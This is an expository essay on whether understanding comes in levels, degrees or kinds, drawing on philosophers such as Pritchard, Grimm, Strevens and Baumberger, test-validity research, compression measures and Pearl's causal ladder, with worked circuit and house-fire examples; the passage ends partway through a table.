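# Levels of Understanding: How Philosophy, Psychology and Education Grade Understanding, and Whether the Grades Can Be Measured

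## What it means for understanding to have levels

People understand things more or less well, and sometimes the difference seems to be one of kind. A student may be able to repeat an explanation without seeing what depends on what, or may see that but be unable to apply the idea to an unfamiliar problem. Philosophers, psychologists and teachers have used such differences to grade understanding into levels. Some schemes classify exam questions, others classify pupils, and a few try to define how understanding something differs from knowing a fact about it. For all of these schemes, it is uncertain whether the levels really come in an order and whether a test can show which level someone has reached.

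A tripped circuit breaker shows the differences on a small scale. A kitchen circuit runs at 230 volts through a breaker, a switch that cuts the power when the current passes a set limit, here 16 amps. Someone turns on a 2,200-watt kettle while a 2,000-watt heater is running, and the power goes off. To get the current in amps, divide the power in watts by the voltage. The kettle draws 9.6 amps and the heater 8.7, which makes 18.3. (A real breaker will carry a small overload for some time before it cuts out. The example treats the limit as sharp.)

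Suppose the householder explains this to a guest, who can then repeat that the kettle and the heater were on together, drew too much current and tripped the breaker. The guest has at least *parsed* the explanation, which means taking in its form and literal content, such as its wording, its grammar and the steps it states. A guest who has only parsed it could write it out perfectly without knowing whether turning the heater down would have helped. *Causal understanding* is being able to say what a result depends on and what would have happened had something been different. A guest with causal understanding could say that with the heater at 1,000 watts the total would have been 13.9 amps and the power would have stayed on, and that a kettle of another colour would have changed nothing.

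Months later the guest is on a building site, about to run a 1,500-watt compressor and a 1,200-watt saw on a 20-amp circuit at 110 volts. Together they would draw 24.5 amps, so the breaker would trip. Someone who had learned from the kitchen only that 4,200 watts is too much would not predict this, because the tools need just 2,700 watts and the breaker has a higher limit than the kitchen's. Predicting it takes *transfer*, which is using what one learned in one case to deal with a different one. Transfer is near if the cases are alike, as two overloaded circuits are, and far if they are not. Seeing the same pattern in a bridge that can bear either of two lorries but not both would be farther transfer.

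Causal understanding and transfer often occur together. The car mechanic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) can foresee how changing one part of an engine will affect the rest, and can also make sense of unfamiliar engines. He may have reached two levels of understanding, or he may have one ability that he uses on easier and harder cases.

### Degree, kind and level

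Talk of "levels" conflates three claims that each need their own support: that understanding comes in degrees, that it comes in distinct kinds, and that these kinds can be ranked from lower to higher.

Hardly anyone disputes that understanding comes in degrees, though philosophers disagree about what the scale measures. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, point out that people can understand things superficially or in depth, partly or fully, and that this is compatible with a minimum below which someone doesn't understand at all. A *degree of understanding* is a position on this continuous scale. The guest who can work out the total for two appliances has some understanding of overloads. A guest who also knows that a compressor's motor draws a surge of current when it starts has more, and no boundary lies between them. Baumberger (2019) argues in *Explicating Objectual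 Understanding* that where people draw the line for plain "understands" depends on the occasion. The first guest understands overloads well enough for a kitchen but not for an electrician's exam.

Even if understanding comes in degrees, it may not be possible to rank every case on a single scale. Baumberger holds that the quality of a person's understanding depends on several things, including how well she can use a theory and how well the theory fits the facts, and that no general formula says how to weigh them. One pupil might apply a crude picture of circuits fluently, while another has an accurate picture but can barely use it. Which of them understands circuits better depends on what the understanding is for. In Baumberger's examples, fit with the facts matters more to scientists who want reliable projections of regional climate, while ease of use matters more in many classrooms.

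The claim that understanding comes in different kinds is independent of the claims above. A taxi driver understands a car well enough to drive it but may be helpless when it breaks down, and a shipyard owner may know exactly what the ships can do but be unable to sail one. De Jong and De Haro (2025) use these cases in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* to introduce three types of understanding of technology, distinguished by what the person must decide. An operator starts with a given aim and a given device, a designer has the aim and must come up with the device, and an innovator must decide both. They call the innovator's case "maximal" and the operator's "minimal", terms that describe how much is left open to choice rather than how well the person understands. Each type has its own scale, and a superb designer can be a mediocre operator.

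An account can also sort understanding by both kind and degree. *Forms of Understanding of XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023; XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence) separates *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, from *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something, and lets each run from shallow to deep. Its example is a short program that prints the song about ninety-nine bottles by repeating some lines of code as long as a counter stays above zero. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the lines repeat under that condition, while someone with deep comprehension sees that the repeated lines also lower the counter and so end the repetition. Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but rearranging the program so that it stops printing "1 bottles" requires deep enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues treat the passage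 from shallow to deep as fluid, and they think that deep enabledness usually needs deep comprehension.

A rough test of whether two levels of understanding differ in kind or only in degree is whether more of the lower one would ever amount to the higher one. Baumberger applies something like this test to the philosopher Stephen Grimm's contrast between "animal" understanding, a reliable grasp of what depends on what that even young children may have, and "reflective" understanding, which requires putting those dependencies into words. A child could go on learning dependencies for years without being able to put any of them into words, so the two differ in kind.

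A *level of understanding*, in the strict sense, is one of a small number of ordered categories, each supposedly different in kind from the one below. The claim that understanding has levels is the most demanding of the three, because it requires both distinct kinds and an order among them. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, combine it with the claim about degrees. They call understanding a matter of degree and propose to measure it on three levels: having the relevant information, being able to construct an explanation, and being able to infer how things would have gone under other circumstances. In the kitchen example, the matching questions would be what the breaker's limit is, why it tripped, and what would have happened with the heater on low. Whether these three are levels in the strict sense depends on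 what is supposed to determine their order.

### What puts levels in order

Difficulty is the obvious candidate for ordering levels of understanding, though it doesn't distinguish between the kinds of knowledge that tasks require. Testers can rank tasks by how able a person has to be to succeed at them. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* quotes the psychologist Thurstone's definition of a person's ability at a kind of task as the difficulty at which he has an even chance of success, given unlimited time. This definition puts people and tasks on one scale. If a circuit breaker trips while a heater is running, nearly everyone can say whether it would have tripped with the heater off, but almost no one can say which letter the manufacturer stamped on it. Ranking by difficulty therefore places knowledge of a bare fact above causal understanding.

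A stronger claim is that nobody can reach the higher level without the lower one. If this is true at every level, the scheme is a *cumulative hierarchy*. Researchers can check this against test data by looking for people who have a higher level but lack a lower one. Barman and colleagues claim this kind of order. They hold that people must be able to answer what-questions to reach higher levels, and that anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but not necessarily the reverse.

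The step between why and what-if is open to doubt. Imagine a householder who has learned by trial and error that the kettle and the heater will run together as long as the heater is on low. He can answer the what-if question correctly but cannot explain the answer, which is roughly what Grimm calls animal understanding. Barman and colleagues could reply that they require a broad range of correct what-if answers, and he has only one. But someone who had tried every appliance in the house would have a broad range and might still have nothing to say about current. The reply works only if "broad" includes cases the person could not have learned by trying, and what-if questions about those cases are tests of transfer.

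A third sort of order comes from logical strength, so no data could upset it. Anyone who can predict the current to within one amp can predict it to within five, because the stricter standard includes the looser one. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds a formal logic with this type of order for *understanding-why*, which is understanding why one particular thing is so. In the paper's example, a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count in a classroom as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but not in an undergraduate seminar. The undergraduate may count as understanding it in the seminar, but not before a panel of astrophysicists. The standard rises from one setting to the next, while each person's understanding stays the same.

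In the logic, every explanation carries a grade, a whole number. Wei defines the set $E_n$ as all explanations whose grade is at least $n$:

$$E_n = \{t \in E \mid \mathrm{gr}(t) \geq n\}$$

An explanation of grade 3 therefore belongs to $E_2$ and $E_1$ as well, so anyone who meets the third standard also meets the two below it. Level 1 is a minimal foothold, level 2 is everyday understanding, and some higher level is a typical scientist's understanding. Ideal understanding means meeting every finite standard. Wei notes that the astrophysicist meets the child's standard without needing to have the child's particular explanation.

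Wei leaves open which features make one standard stronger than another, but mentions specificity, systematic integration and robustness under changed conditions as possibilities. The order of a scheme's levels is guaranteed only if each level keeps everything the level below required and adds to it. If level 2 requires precision and level 3 requires breadth instead, level 3 may well be harder, or better, but it is not logically stronger, because someone could meet it while failing level 2.

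### Grading questions, answers, learners and mental pictures

The idea of levels comes naturally enough that people make their own scales of understanding. In *Understanding your understanding*, posted on the web forum LessWrong by March 2010, the contributor SilasBarta set out four levels so that people arguing there could say what they meant when they claimed to understand something. At level 0, a person knows only the labels for a phenomenon. At level 1, they can predict it but see it as unconnected to anything else. At level 2, their model of it connects with the rest of what they know. At level 3, they could work out the model again if they forgot it.

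One reader applied the scheme to the question of why a racing car sounds high-pitched as it approaches and low-pitched as it leaves. The reader put someone who says this is the Doppler effect at level 0, and someone who recites the equation at level 1. Level 2 was for someone who knows the equation and can also explain that the car catches up with its own sound waves and so shortens them. Level 3 was for someone who has forgotten the equation but offers to derive it on the spot. Another reader could give the explanation, did not know the equation and could probably derive it given time, and he asked whether that put him at 2, 3 or 2.8. He suggested that the scheme is not a straight ladder if level 2 requires the equation and level 3 does not. SilasBarta answered that the levels were never fully discrete and that someone could conceivably complete them out of order, though this should be extremely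 unusual.

Some of the trouble comes from grading both answers and learners. The reader's four examples are answers to the same question, but level 3, as SilasBarta defined it, describes a learner who could rebuild the knowledge after losing it. A fluent level 2 answer may come from such a learner or from somebody who read the explanation yesterday.

Questions can also be graded, and teachers often grade them because they can do so before anyone sits the exam. But a question's grade does not determine the grade of the answer. "Why did the breaker trip?" is a why-question, yet the guest who has only parsed the householder's explanation can answer it by reciting that explanation. One answer does not determine the learner's grade either, because someone who understands circuits well may understand little about plumbing.

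That leaves the *mental representation*, the picture in the learner's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher John Greco distinguishes the thing a person understands from the representation through which she understands it, as the streets of Manhattan differ from a map of them. One could grade the representation. A guest might picture each appliance adding to a total current, which determines whether the breaker trips, or might picture a breaker that trips whenever two large appliances are on. But nobody can observe these pictures directly. Barman and colleagues conclude that testers should grade abilities rather than representations, and they note that examiners of human beings have always done so. Someone who thinks the picture is what matters can answer that exams are a way of finding out about it. The two sides may set the same exam and disagree about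 whether its marks measure the learner's abilities or provide evidence of her mental representation.

### From a concept to a score

To *operationalise* a concept is to turn it into a procedure that yields a score or a category. Barman and colleagues operationalise scientific understanding as performance on what-, why- and what-if questions. Such a procedure has *construct validity* to the degree that its results reflect the property it is supposed to measure. The classic statement of this idea is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defines a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume to show up in test performance. A person either has or lacks some constructs, such as amnesia, and has others, such as cheerfulness, to some degree. Understanding could be either kind, and choosing a procedure tends to settle the question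 in advance. Marking pupils out of twenty treats understanding as a matter of degree, like cheerfulness, while sorting them into levels treats it more like amnesia.

A low mark in mathematics may partly reflect poor reading, because pupils have to read word problems before they can solve them. In *Fluency Is Good, but Comprehension Is Better*, Treutlein (2026) used data on fifth-graders from a large German survey, which tested reading speed by giving pupils two minutes to judge up to 51 sentences true or false. Pupils who read slowly or understood little of what they read scored lower on word problems than typical readers. Comprehension mattered more than speed, and good comprehension could make up for slow reading, but fast reading could not make up for poor comprehension.

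The reading that mathematics tests require explains only part of the link between reading and mathematics scores, and it is hard to say how much. The skills may share causes, and Treutlein cites twin studies in which common genetic factors account for much of the link. Comprehension also mattered in earlier studies where the researchers read the problems aloud. Reading speed seems simply to contaminate the mathematics score. Comprehension is a less clear case, since a pupil who cannot work out what situation a word problem describes has arguably failed to understand the problem. An examiner should try to keep comprehension out of the score when testing arithmetic itself, but should probably leave it in when testing whether pupils can use arithmetic.

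Time limits cause a similar problem. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* describes "speeded" tests, which most people cannot finish but which are still scored on correct answers. The score therefore mixes how much people can do with how fast they do it. Thurstone's definition of ability excludes speed by assuming unlimited time.

Cronbach and Meehl thought no single check could settle what a test measures. In their hypothetical example, test scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, but barely correlate with the students' career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely interpretation. Validating a test means thinking up rival interpretations and finding evidence on which they differ.

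An obvious rival interpretation of correct answers to the circuit questions is that the pupil has memorised a recipe, "add the watts, divide by the volts, compare with the number on the breaker". Such a pupil would get both the kitchen and the building site right, but might have no idea why the watts need adding. Reading the questions aloud or giving more time would not expose this. An examiner would need a case where the recipe fails, such as a kettle and a heater on separate circuits. A pupil following the recipe would still add their watts and predict a trip, but neither breaker would trip.

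## Knowing a cause and understanding it: the example of the house fire

A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. A fire officer tells the father that faulty wiring caused the fire, and when his young son asks why the house burned, the father tells him the same thing. In *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2009) uses this story to distinguish knowing why something happened from understanding why. The boy seems to know why the house burned, since he heard the right cause from someone who had learned it from an expert. But Pritchard thinks he doesn't understand why, because he has "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire".

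The boy got his answer from somebody else, but that alone can't explain why he doesn't understand the fire. If a colleague arrives late and blames the traffic, the person waiting understands straight away why she is late. According to Grimm, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understanding passes from one person to another when the listener already has the concepts that the explanation relies on. The person waiting knows how traffic delays cars, but the boy doesn't know how a wire could start a house fire.

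If Pritchard is right, knowing a cause and understanding it differ in kind and could be two levels. But if the boy merely knows less than the fire officer, they are at different points on one scale.

### What the boy lacks

Alison Hills, a philosopher who agrees with Pritchard about such cases, thinks the boy lacks certain abilities that come with understanding. People who understand why a house burned down can follow someone else's explanation of the fire and put it in their own words. If they hear only about the faulty wiring, they can infer that a fire was likely, and if they hear only about the fire, they can give the wiring as the explanation. They can also make both inferences in similar cases, such as a caravan with a frayed heater cable. The boy clearly has only one of these six abilities. He can name the cause of this fire because he learned that answer. He might infer the fire from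 the wiring if someone prompted him, but he could not make either inference about the caravan.

Hills's own example is about morality, and Grimm retells it in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. Someone learns from a trustworthy authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. If a friend then asks her about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions, she may not know what to say. Hills's account therefore depends largely on how people handle similar cases, or near transfer.

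James Woodward, a philosopher of science, holds that a good explanation lets people answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The boy can answer one of these: he can reason that if the wiring had been sound, the house would probably still be standing. Other changes are harder for him. Suppose, to simplify, that the house burns only when four conditions hold together: the wiring is faulty, the power is on, the wires run past something that burns easily, and no safety switch cuts the current in time. Each condition may hold or fail, which gives 16 possible situations, and the house burns in one of them. A boy who expects a fire whenever the wiring is faulty, and only then, is right about nine of the 16: the eight with sound wiring and the one in which all four conditions hold. In the other seven he wrongly predicts a fire, even when the power is off.

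Grimm has described the mental picture that such answers require as a kind of map whose points are variables. A person who changes the value at one point can work out what will change elsewhere. The boy's map has two points, wiring and fire, and he has come across only one value of each. Daniel Wilkenfeld defines understanding something as having a mental representation of it that one could alter in small ways to draw useful conclusions about it or act on it successfully. The boy's representation may be little more than a sentence, in which he could replace "wiring" with "plumbing" and have no reason to find the result strange. Researchers have since built a scale, based on Wilkenfeld's definition, for grading people's understanding of computer programs.

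All of these accounts concern what a person can do with an explanation, whereas Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, considers what the person can recognise. He starts from the common view that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and he proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. Grasp improves with accuracy, which is how reliably someone tells instances from non-instances, and with scope, which is the variety of instances she can deal with. Speed alone doesn't improve grasp, so a pupil who gets faster at long division through practice doesn't thereby grasp division better. The boy can recognise a burning house as well as anyone, but he couldn't pick out a faulty cable, or distinguish a fire caused by a fault from a fire in a house that merely had one. He therefore grasps the effect,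 but not the cause or the connection between them.

Strevens and Hills would disagree about a child who has just learned what a prime number is. She can check that 41 is prime and, with enough patience, could check any other number, but she can't prove anything about primes or use them to explain anything. Strevens says she grasps primes firmly but lacks a further understanding of their role among the numbers. On an account like Hills's, her inability to use the idea weakens the grasp itself. If Strevens is right, recognising the parts of an explanation comes before understanding why, because a person understands why by grasping the parts and how they fit together. A scheme of levels needs an order of this kind, but Strevens develops his account mainly for simple properties and only sketches how it would extend to causal relations.

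### Whether the boy simply knows less

Other philosophers think the boy needs only more knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, quotes the philosopher of science Peter Lipton, for whom understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Paulina Sliwa holds that knowing why something is so is necessary and sufficient for understanding why. On her view, if the boy really knows why the house burned down, he understands why, and Pritchard has misjudged the case. A milder view is that he does understand why, but very little. Wei allows for this in the logic of graded explanations by treating bare knowledge of a reason as level 1, or minimal understanding.

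In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa uses the term "explanatory nexus" for the set of all correct explanations of an event and the relations among them. He holds that, other things being equal, someone who grasps more of the nexus understands the event better. Oxygen is in the nexus of every fire but is rarely the best explanation of one, and someone who sees why has grasped a relation within the nexus as well as another cause. Someone who can say whether damp in the walls started the fire through the wiring or independently of it has also grasped a relation. The boy knows one explanation in the nexus and none of the relations.

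The 16 situations seem to support this reply. If the boy learns that the power must also be on, his score rises from 9 to 13. Learning about the flammable material brings it to 15, and learning about the safety switch brings it to 16. He improves with each fact and never crosses from one kind of state into another. But he could also memorize the four conditions as a rhyme and score 16 without any idea why they matter, and Pritchard's complaint would still apply to him.

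Wei describes an earlier logic that puts the complaint in symbols. It requires two explanations, one of the event and one of why the first explanation works:

$$\exists t_1 \exists t_2\, \mathsf{K}_i(t_2 : (t_1 : \varphi))$$

Here $\varphi$ is the fact that the house burned down, $t_1$ explains it, $t_2$ explains why $t_1$ explains it, and $\mathsf{K}_i$ means that person $i$ knows the statement written after it. The boy knows $t_1$, that the wiring was faulty, but not $t_2$, which would be something like the fact that a bad connection gives off heat. But his father could tell him $t_2$ as well. The boy could then repeat two sentences instead of one, and it is not obvious that he would understand.

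Grimm argues that sentences alone are never enough for understanding. Someone who reads on a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows the sum but doesn't see that it has to come out that way. If a friend adds that the sum is *necessarily* 293, she has a second true sentence and still doesn't see it. Grimm concludes that she lacks a grasp of the relation between the numbers, from which the sentence about them would follow. He thinks "knowledge of causes" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean accepting that the house burned because of the wiring, or seeing how the fire depended on the wiring, and only the latter amounts to understanding. Grimm thus still claims that understanding is knowledge, but he now holds that the boy knows the cause in a different way, rather than having a smaller amount of the same knowledge.

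Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, deals with the heap of sentences differently. He imagines someone who knows everything about a phenomenon but learned each fact from a different informant and never put them together. This person understands little, so Kelp requires knowledge to be well connected. A person's beliefs must rest on one another in a way that reflects which facts explain or support which. A boy who had memorised the rhyme would fail this requirement, because none of his four beliefs rests on any other.

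The house fire is not an ideal test of these replies because, as Grimm notes, the boy may not understand the words "faulty wiring" well enough to believe what his father tells him. In that case he has at most parsed the explanation and doesn't know the cause. Strevens has a cleaner case, in which a physics student has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope when gravity pulls it straight down. The slope pushes back on the block at right angles to its surface, and the two forces add up to one that points down the slope. Beginners find this hard because the slope doesn't seem to be doing anything. The student has learned to draw the arrow for the slope's push correctly every time, and knows from a good teacher that the explanation is right. But in other problems he puts such arrows in the wrong places or leaves them out. Strevens holds that he has the knowledge but doesn't grasp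 the explanation.

A defender of the knowledge view can answer that the student knows less than his teacher, because he doesn't know when surfaces push back. The same answer applies to any failure, since anyone who gets a new case wrong didn't know something about that case. Defenders of the knowledge view also deny that abilities set understanding apart. Emily Sullivan points out that to know a traffic light is red, a person must be able to notice if it were green, and Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". Strevens himself thinks it unwise to insist on a sharp line between the two camps. The camps disagree about how to describe the boy and the student, but I doubt that either could write an exam question that the other would have to mark differently.

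Another objection to the reply that understanding is just more knowledge is that people sometimes seem to understand without knowing. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader who happens to pick up the only accurate history of the Comanche among shelves of inaccurate ones. He says that she understands why the Comanche dominated the southern plains but doesn't know why, because she found the right book by luck. If he is right, knowing is not a level below understanding, since people can understand without knowing. Grimm answers with a blacksmith who entertains visitors by heating his anvil so that a chestnut bursts just as his hammer touches it. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself breaks the chestnut. A visitor who sees this and believes that the hammer broke the chestnut is right, but Grimm thinks that she neither knows nor understands why it broke.

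Kelp adds a sect leader who makes up a theory of a biological phenomenon to suit his own interests and, by chance, arrives at exactly the same beliefs as a careful biologist. Kelp thinks the biologist understands the phenomenon better, although their beliefs are the same. Pritchard takes a middle position. In his view, someone who happens to ask the one honest witness among many mistaken ones can understand without knowing, but someone who hears a lie that happens to be true neither understands nor knows. These arguments rest on judgments about imaginary people, and according to the Encyclopedia, studies that asked for such judgments gave only mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck.

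### Starting from a minimum, a maximum or neither

Kelp's and Baumberger's accounts are both about *objectual understanding*, which is understanding a whole subject, such as the tides or the First World War, rather than why one thing happened. Baumberger classifies theories of degrees of understanding by where they start.

Grimm starts from a minimum, the "animal" understanding described earlier, and adds the ability to put it into words. Baumberger sees a dilemma in this approach. If the minimum leaves out some of the respects in which understanding can improve, it isn't clear why good understanding counts as more understanding rather than as understanding combined with something else. If the minimum includes them all, it will usually be too demanding and deny understanding to people who plainly have some. The boy illustrates the first problem. Suppose he comes to see that bad wires get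 hot and hot things start fires, and a year later learns to explain this clearly. Whether his understanding has improved or he has only become better at talking depends on whether putting things into words was part of understanding from the start.

Kelp starts from maximal understanding, which is knowing everything about a phenomenon in a fully connected way, and grades everyone else by how close they come to it. Baumberger attributes a similar approach to Khalifa's earlier work, where the maximum is knowing the best explanation. In his book, Khalifa instead starts with minimal understanding and a rule for comparing people, then defines ideal understanding as a state that nobody could logically improve on. Baumberger's main objection to starting from a maximum is that there may be no maximum that holds in every context. If some things can be understood but have no explanation, as Kvanvig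 argues, then fully understanding them can't mean knowing the best explanation.

It is also unclear how far the boy is from Kelp's maximum, because Kelp gives no general way of measuring the distance. He does say that someone is close enough to count as understanding in a given setting if they know enough to succeed at the tasks it requires, supposing they also had the necessary skills. If the only task were to fill in "cause of fire" on an insurance form, the boy would seem to know enough. Pritchard would presumably reject this result. Kelp could reply that the settings in which people ask whether the boy understands always require more than that.

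Baumberger prefers to say directly what makes one person's understanding better than another's, and he credits Wilkenfeld with the same approach. For Wilkenfeld, understanding improves with the accuracy of the person's representation and with the good inferences she can make from it. Baumberger uses three dimensions. Two were described earlier, the ability to use a theory (which he calls grasp) and fit with the facts. The third is how well justified the person is in relying on the theory. In his example, two climate scientists use the same model. The one who can foresee the effect of changing the model without running it on a computer has the better grasp, and the one who can judge the evidence for it herself, rather than taking her colleagues' word for it, is better justified. Likewise, the father and the fire officer may give the same account of the fire, but the officer is better justified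 because only the officer has examined the cable.

Besides the dimensions, Baumberger requires that the person be sufficiently committed to the theory, which means accepting it and being disposed to use it. A loss adjuster who is sure that the owner set the fire may be able to work out everything that the wiring theory implies, but she doesn't understand the fire by means of that theory, because she doesn't accept it. Baumberger requires acceptance rather than belief because climate scientists rightly use models that they know are false in many details. Once someone is committed enough, stronger commitment doesn't improve their understanding.

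The threshold for plain "understands" depends on the context, and Baumberger allows for two ways of setting it. Each of the three dimensions can have its own minimum, or all three can share one combined minimum, so that strength on one can make up for weakness on another.

### When each of two people leads on one dimension

In the sixteenth century, Ptolemy's theory, which put the Earth at the centre, was easier to use than Copernicus's and predicted the planets better, but Copernicus was right about the Sun. Wilkenfeld thinks it absurd to say that a Ptolemaic astronomer understood the planets better than a Copernican did, while Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers are willing to say it. Baumberger tries to settle the matter by imagining a time when both theories were equally usable and equally good at prediction, and says that the Copernican would then clearly have the better understanding.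 This shows that fit with the facts counts for something, but not who understood the planets better in the sixteenth century, when the theories were not equally usable.

Made-up marks out of ten can illustrate the problem. Suppose a trainee fire investigator has a very accurate account of the house fire but can do little with it, while a veteran has a less accurate account but can easily say what would happen in other houses.

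| | Fit with the facts | Ability to use the account |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 9 | 4 |
| Veteran | 5 | 8 |
| Boy | 4 | 1 |

Both investigators beat the boy on both counts, so they rank above him however much each count matters. Ranking the two investigators against each other requires choosing a weight. If fit with the facts gets weight $w$ and ability gets $1-w$, the trainee scores $4+5w$ and the veteran scores $8-3w$. They tie at 6.5 when $w$ is one half, and the trainee leads at higher values of $w$ and the veteran at lower ones. Without a weight there is only a *partial order*, in which some pairs can be ranked and others cannot.

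Khalifa accepts this. He compares a person who has a very accurate explanation but a weak grasp of the evidence for it with one who has a less accurate explanation but a firm grasp of the evidence. He thinks there may be no clear way to tell who understands better, unless the context shows which matters more. Kelp's rule for comparing people has the same limit. Under this rule, one person understands something better than another if she knows everything relevant that the other knows and more, and if her beliefs and the connections among them include all of the other's. This puts the fire officer above the boy, but it does not rank two people who each know something that the other doesn't.

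Baumberger suggests using intuitive judgments about particular cases to set the weights for a given context. He acknowledges that this looks circular, since he also uses intuitive judgments to test his account, but he replies that modellers calibrate a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. The reply works if people's judgments agree well enough for calibration, and the dispute over Ptolemy gives some reason to doubt that they do.

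Levels can still be defined on a partial order, but who reaches them depends heavily on the definition. If level 2 requires at least six marks on each count, neither investigator reaches it, and both share level 1 with the boy. If it requires 12 marks in total, both investigators reach it with 13, while the boy has five. Separate minimums ensure that everyone at level 2 has the required marks on each count, but they hide how far the investigators are ahead of the boy. A combined minimum places both investigators above the boy, but readers can no longer tell from the level what a person can do.

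### Depth as compression

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) offer a measure that might seem to combine the dimensions. They propose that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts are related that helps a person predict and compress information about it. Understanding is deeper if the model is more compressed, is more accurate and applies to a wider range of data. Prediction and compression go together because nobody needs to store what they can predict.

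The kitchen circuit from earlier can show how this works. Suppose a householder logs the total watts in use on 1,000 evenings and notes each time whether the breaker tripped. Storing the trips takes 1,000 bits, one yes or no for each evening. But the breaker trips above 16 amps, which at 230 volts is 3,680 watts, and someone who knows this can work out the trips from the watts. If it takes about 100 bits to write down the rule, the saving is 900. If the rule is wrong on five evenings, because the breaker tolerated a small overload, it takes about ten bits to say which evening each exception was, and the total is 150. In general, a model $M$ compresses some data $D$ if

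$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model, $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of what remains to be stored once one has the model, and $L(D)$ is the length of the data without it.

Queloz and Beckmann's main example is the study of the planets. Tycho Brahe recorded planetary positions with great precision but couldn't predict them. Johannes Kepler replaced Brahe's catalogue with three laws and a few numbers for each planet. Isaac Newton's laws explained Kepler's and also covered moons, comets, tides and falling bodies, so they compress a much wider range of data. By this measure, each understood the heavens more deeply than the one before. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's catalogue by writing it in shorthand, but would learn nothing about the planets, because shorthand relies on patterns in the notation rather than the patterns in the planets that Kepler found.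 Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject the slogan that understanding simply is compression.

Compression can also go too far. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol, ↑, where $A \uparrow B$ means "not both A and B". But "A or B" then becomes $(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$, and ordinary reasoning gets much longer, so $L(M)$ shrinks by less than $L(D \mid M)$ grows. For someone who studies logic itself, though, it is a real discovery that one symbol is enough, so how deep a compression is depends on what the person is trying to understand.

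The measure's ranking of models depends on how much weight simplicity gets. Queloz and Beckmann let this weight vary by scoring a model on $L(D \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$, where a larger $\lambda$ favours simpler models. Suppose one model takes 100 bits and leaves 400 bits of data to store, and another takes 600 and leaves 50. The simple model has the lower total if $\lambda$ is above 0.7, and the complicated one does if $\lambda$ is below 0.7. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a physicist in search of a unifying law may want a high $\lambda$ and an ethnographer a lower one. They also place forms of understanding on two axes, simplicity and predictive power. A historian's understanding of a period can be simple but weak at prediction, and a large climate model can predict well while being too complicated for anyone to survey. The number $\lambda$ plays the same role as the weight $w$ in the case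 of the two investigators, and somebody still has to choose it.

Compression also can't be used to distinguish the pupil with the memorised recipe from an electrician if the log covers only one kitchen, because both compress it equally well. Queloz and Beckmann can answer that the electrician's model applies to more data, including kettles and heaters on separate circuits. This works as long as the two models predict different results for the wider data, but two causal accounts can agree on all the recorded data.

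### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds. Questions of *association* are about what goes with what, such as how often houses with faulty wiring burn. Questions of *intervention* are about what would happen if someone changed something, such as how many houses would burn if electricians repaired all the wiring. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a house that burned would have survived with sound wiring. Pearl calls this order the ladder of causation. Unlike the other orders in this section, it is supported by a mathematical proof.

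Two models of the fire show the step from association to intervention. Suppose that lightning strikes 100 houses out of 1,000. All 100 have damaged wiring afterwards and burn down, and the other 900 have sound wiring and don't burn. In one model, the lightning damages the wiring and separately sets fire to the roof. In the other, the lightning damages the wiring and the damaged wiring starts the fire. The records for storms, wiring and fires are exactly the same under both models, so no analysis of the records alone could tell them apart. But if electricians could repair each house's wiring the moment lightning damaged it, all 100 houses would still burn under the roof model, and none would burn under the wiring model. Pearl writes $do(\ldots)$ for an intervention, to distinguish it from an observation. Under both models,

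$$P(\text{fire} \mid \text{sound wiring}) = 0$$

but $P(\text{fire} \mid do(\text{sound wiring}))$ is 0.1 under the roof model and 0 under the wiring model.

Showing that experiments can also fall short requires a stranger pair of models. Let $X$ be 0 if a house has an old fuse box and 1 if it has a new one. Let $U$ be 1 if its walls are damp and 0 if they are dry, and let $Y$ be 1 if it burns and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody records $U$. Both $X$ and $U$ are fair coin tosses, independent of each other. In the damp model, $Y = U$, so damp houses burn and dry ones don't, whichever box they have. In the mismatch model, $Y = X \text{ XOR } U$, which is 1 when exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1, so old boxes cause fires in damp houses and new boxes cause them in dry ones.

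| Fuse box ($X$) | Damp ($U$) | Fire in the damp model | Fire in the mismatch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (old) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (new) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

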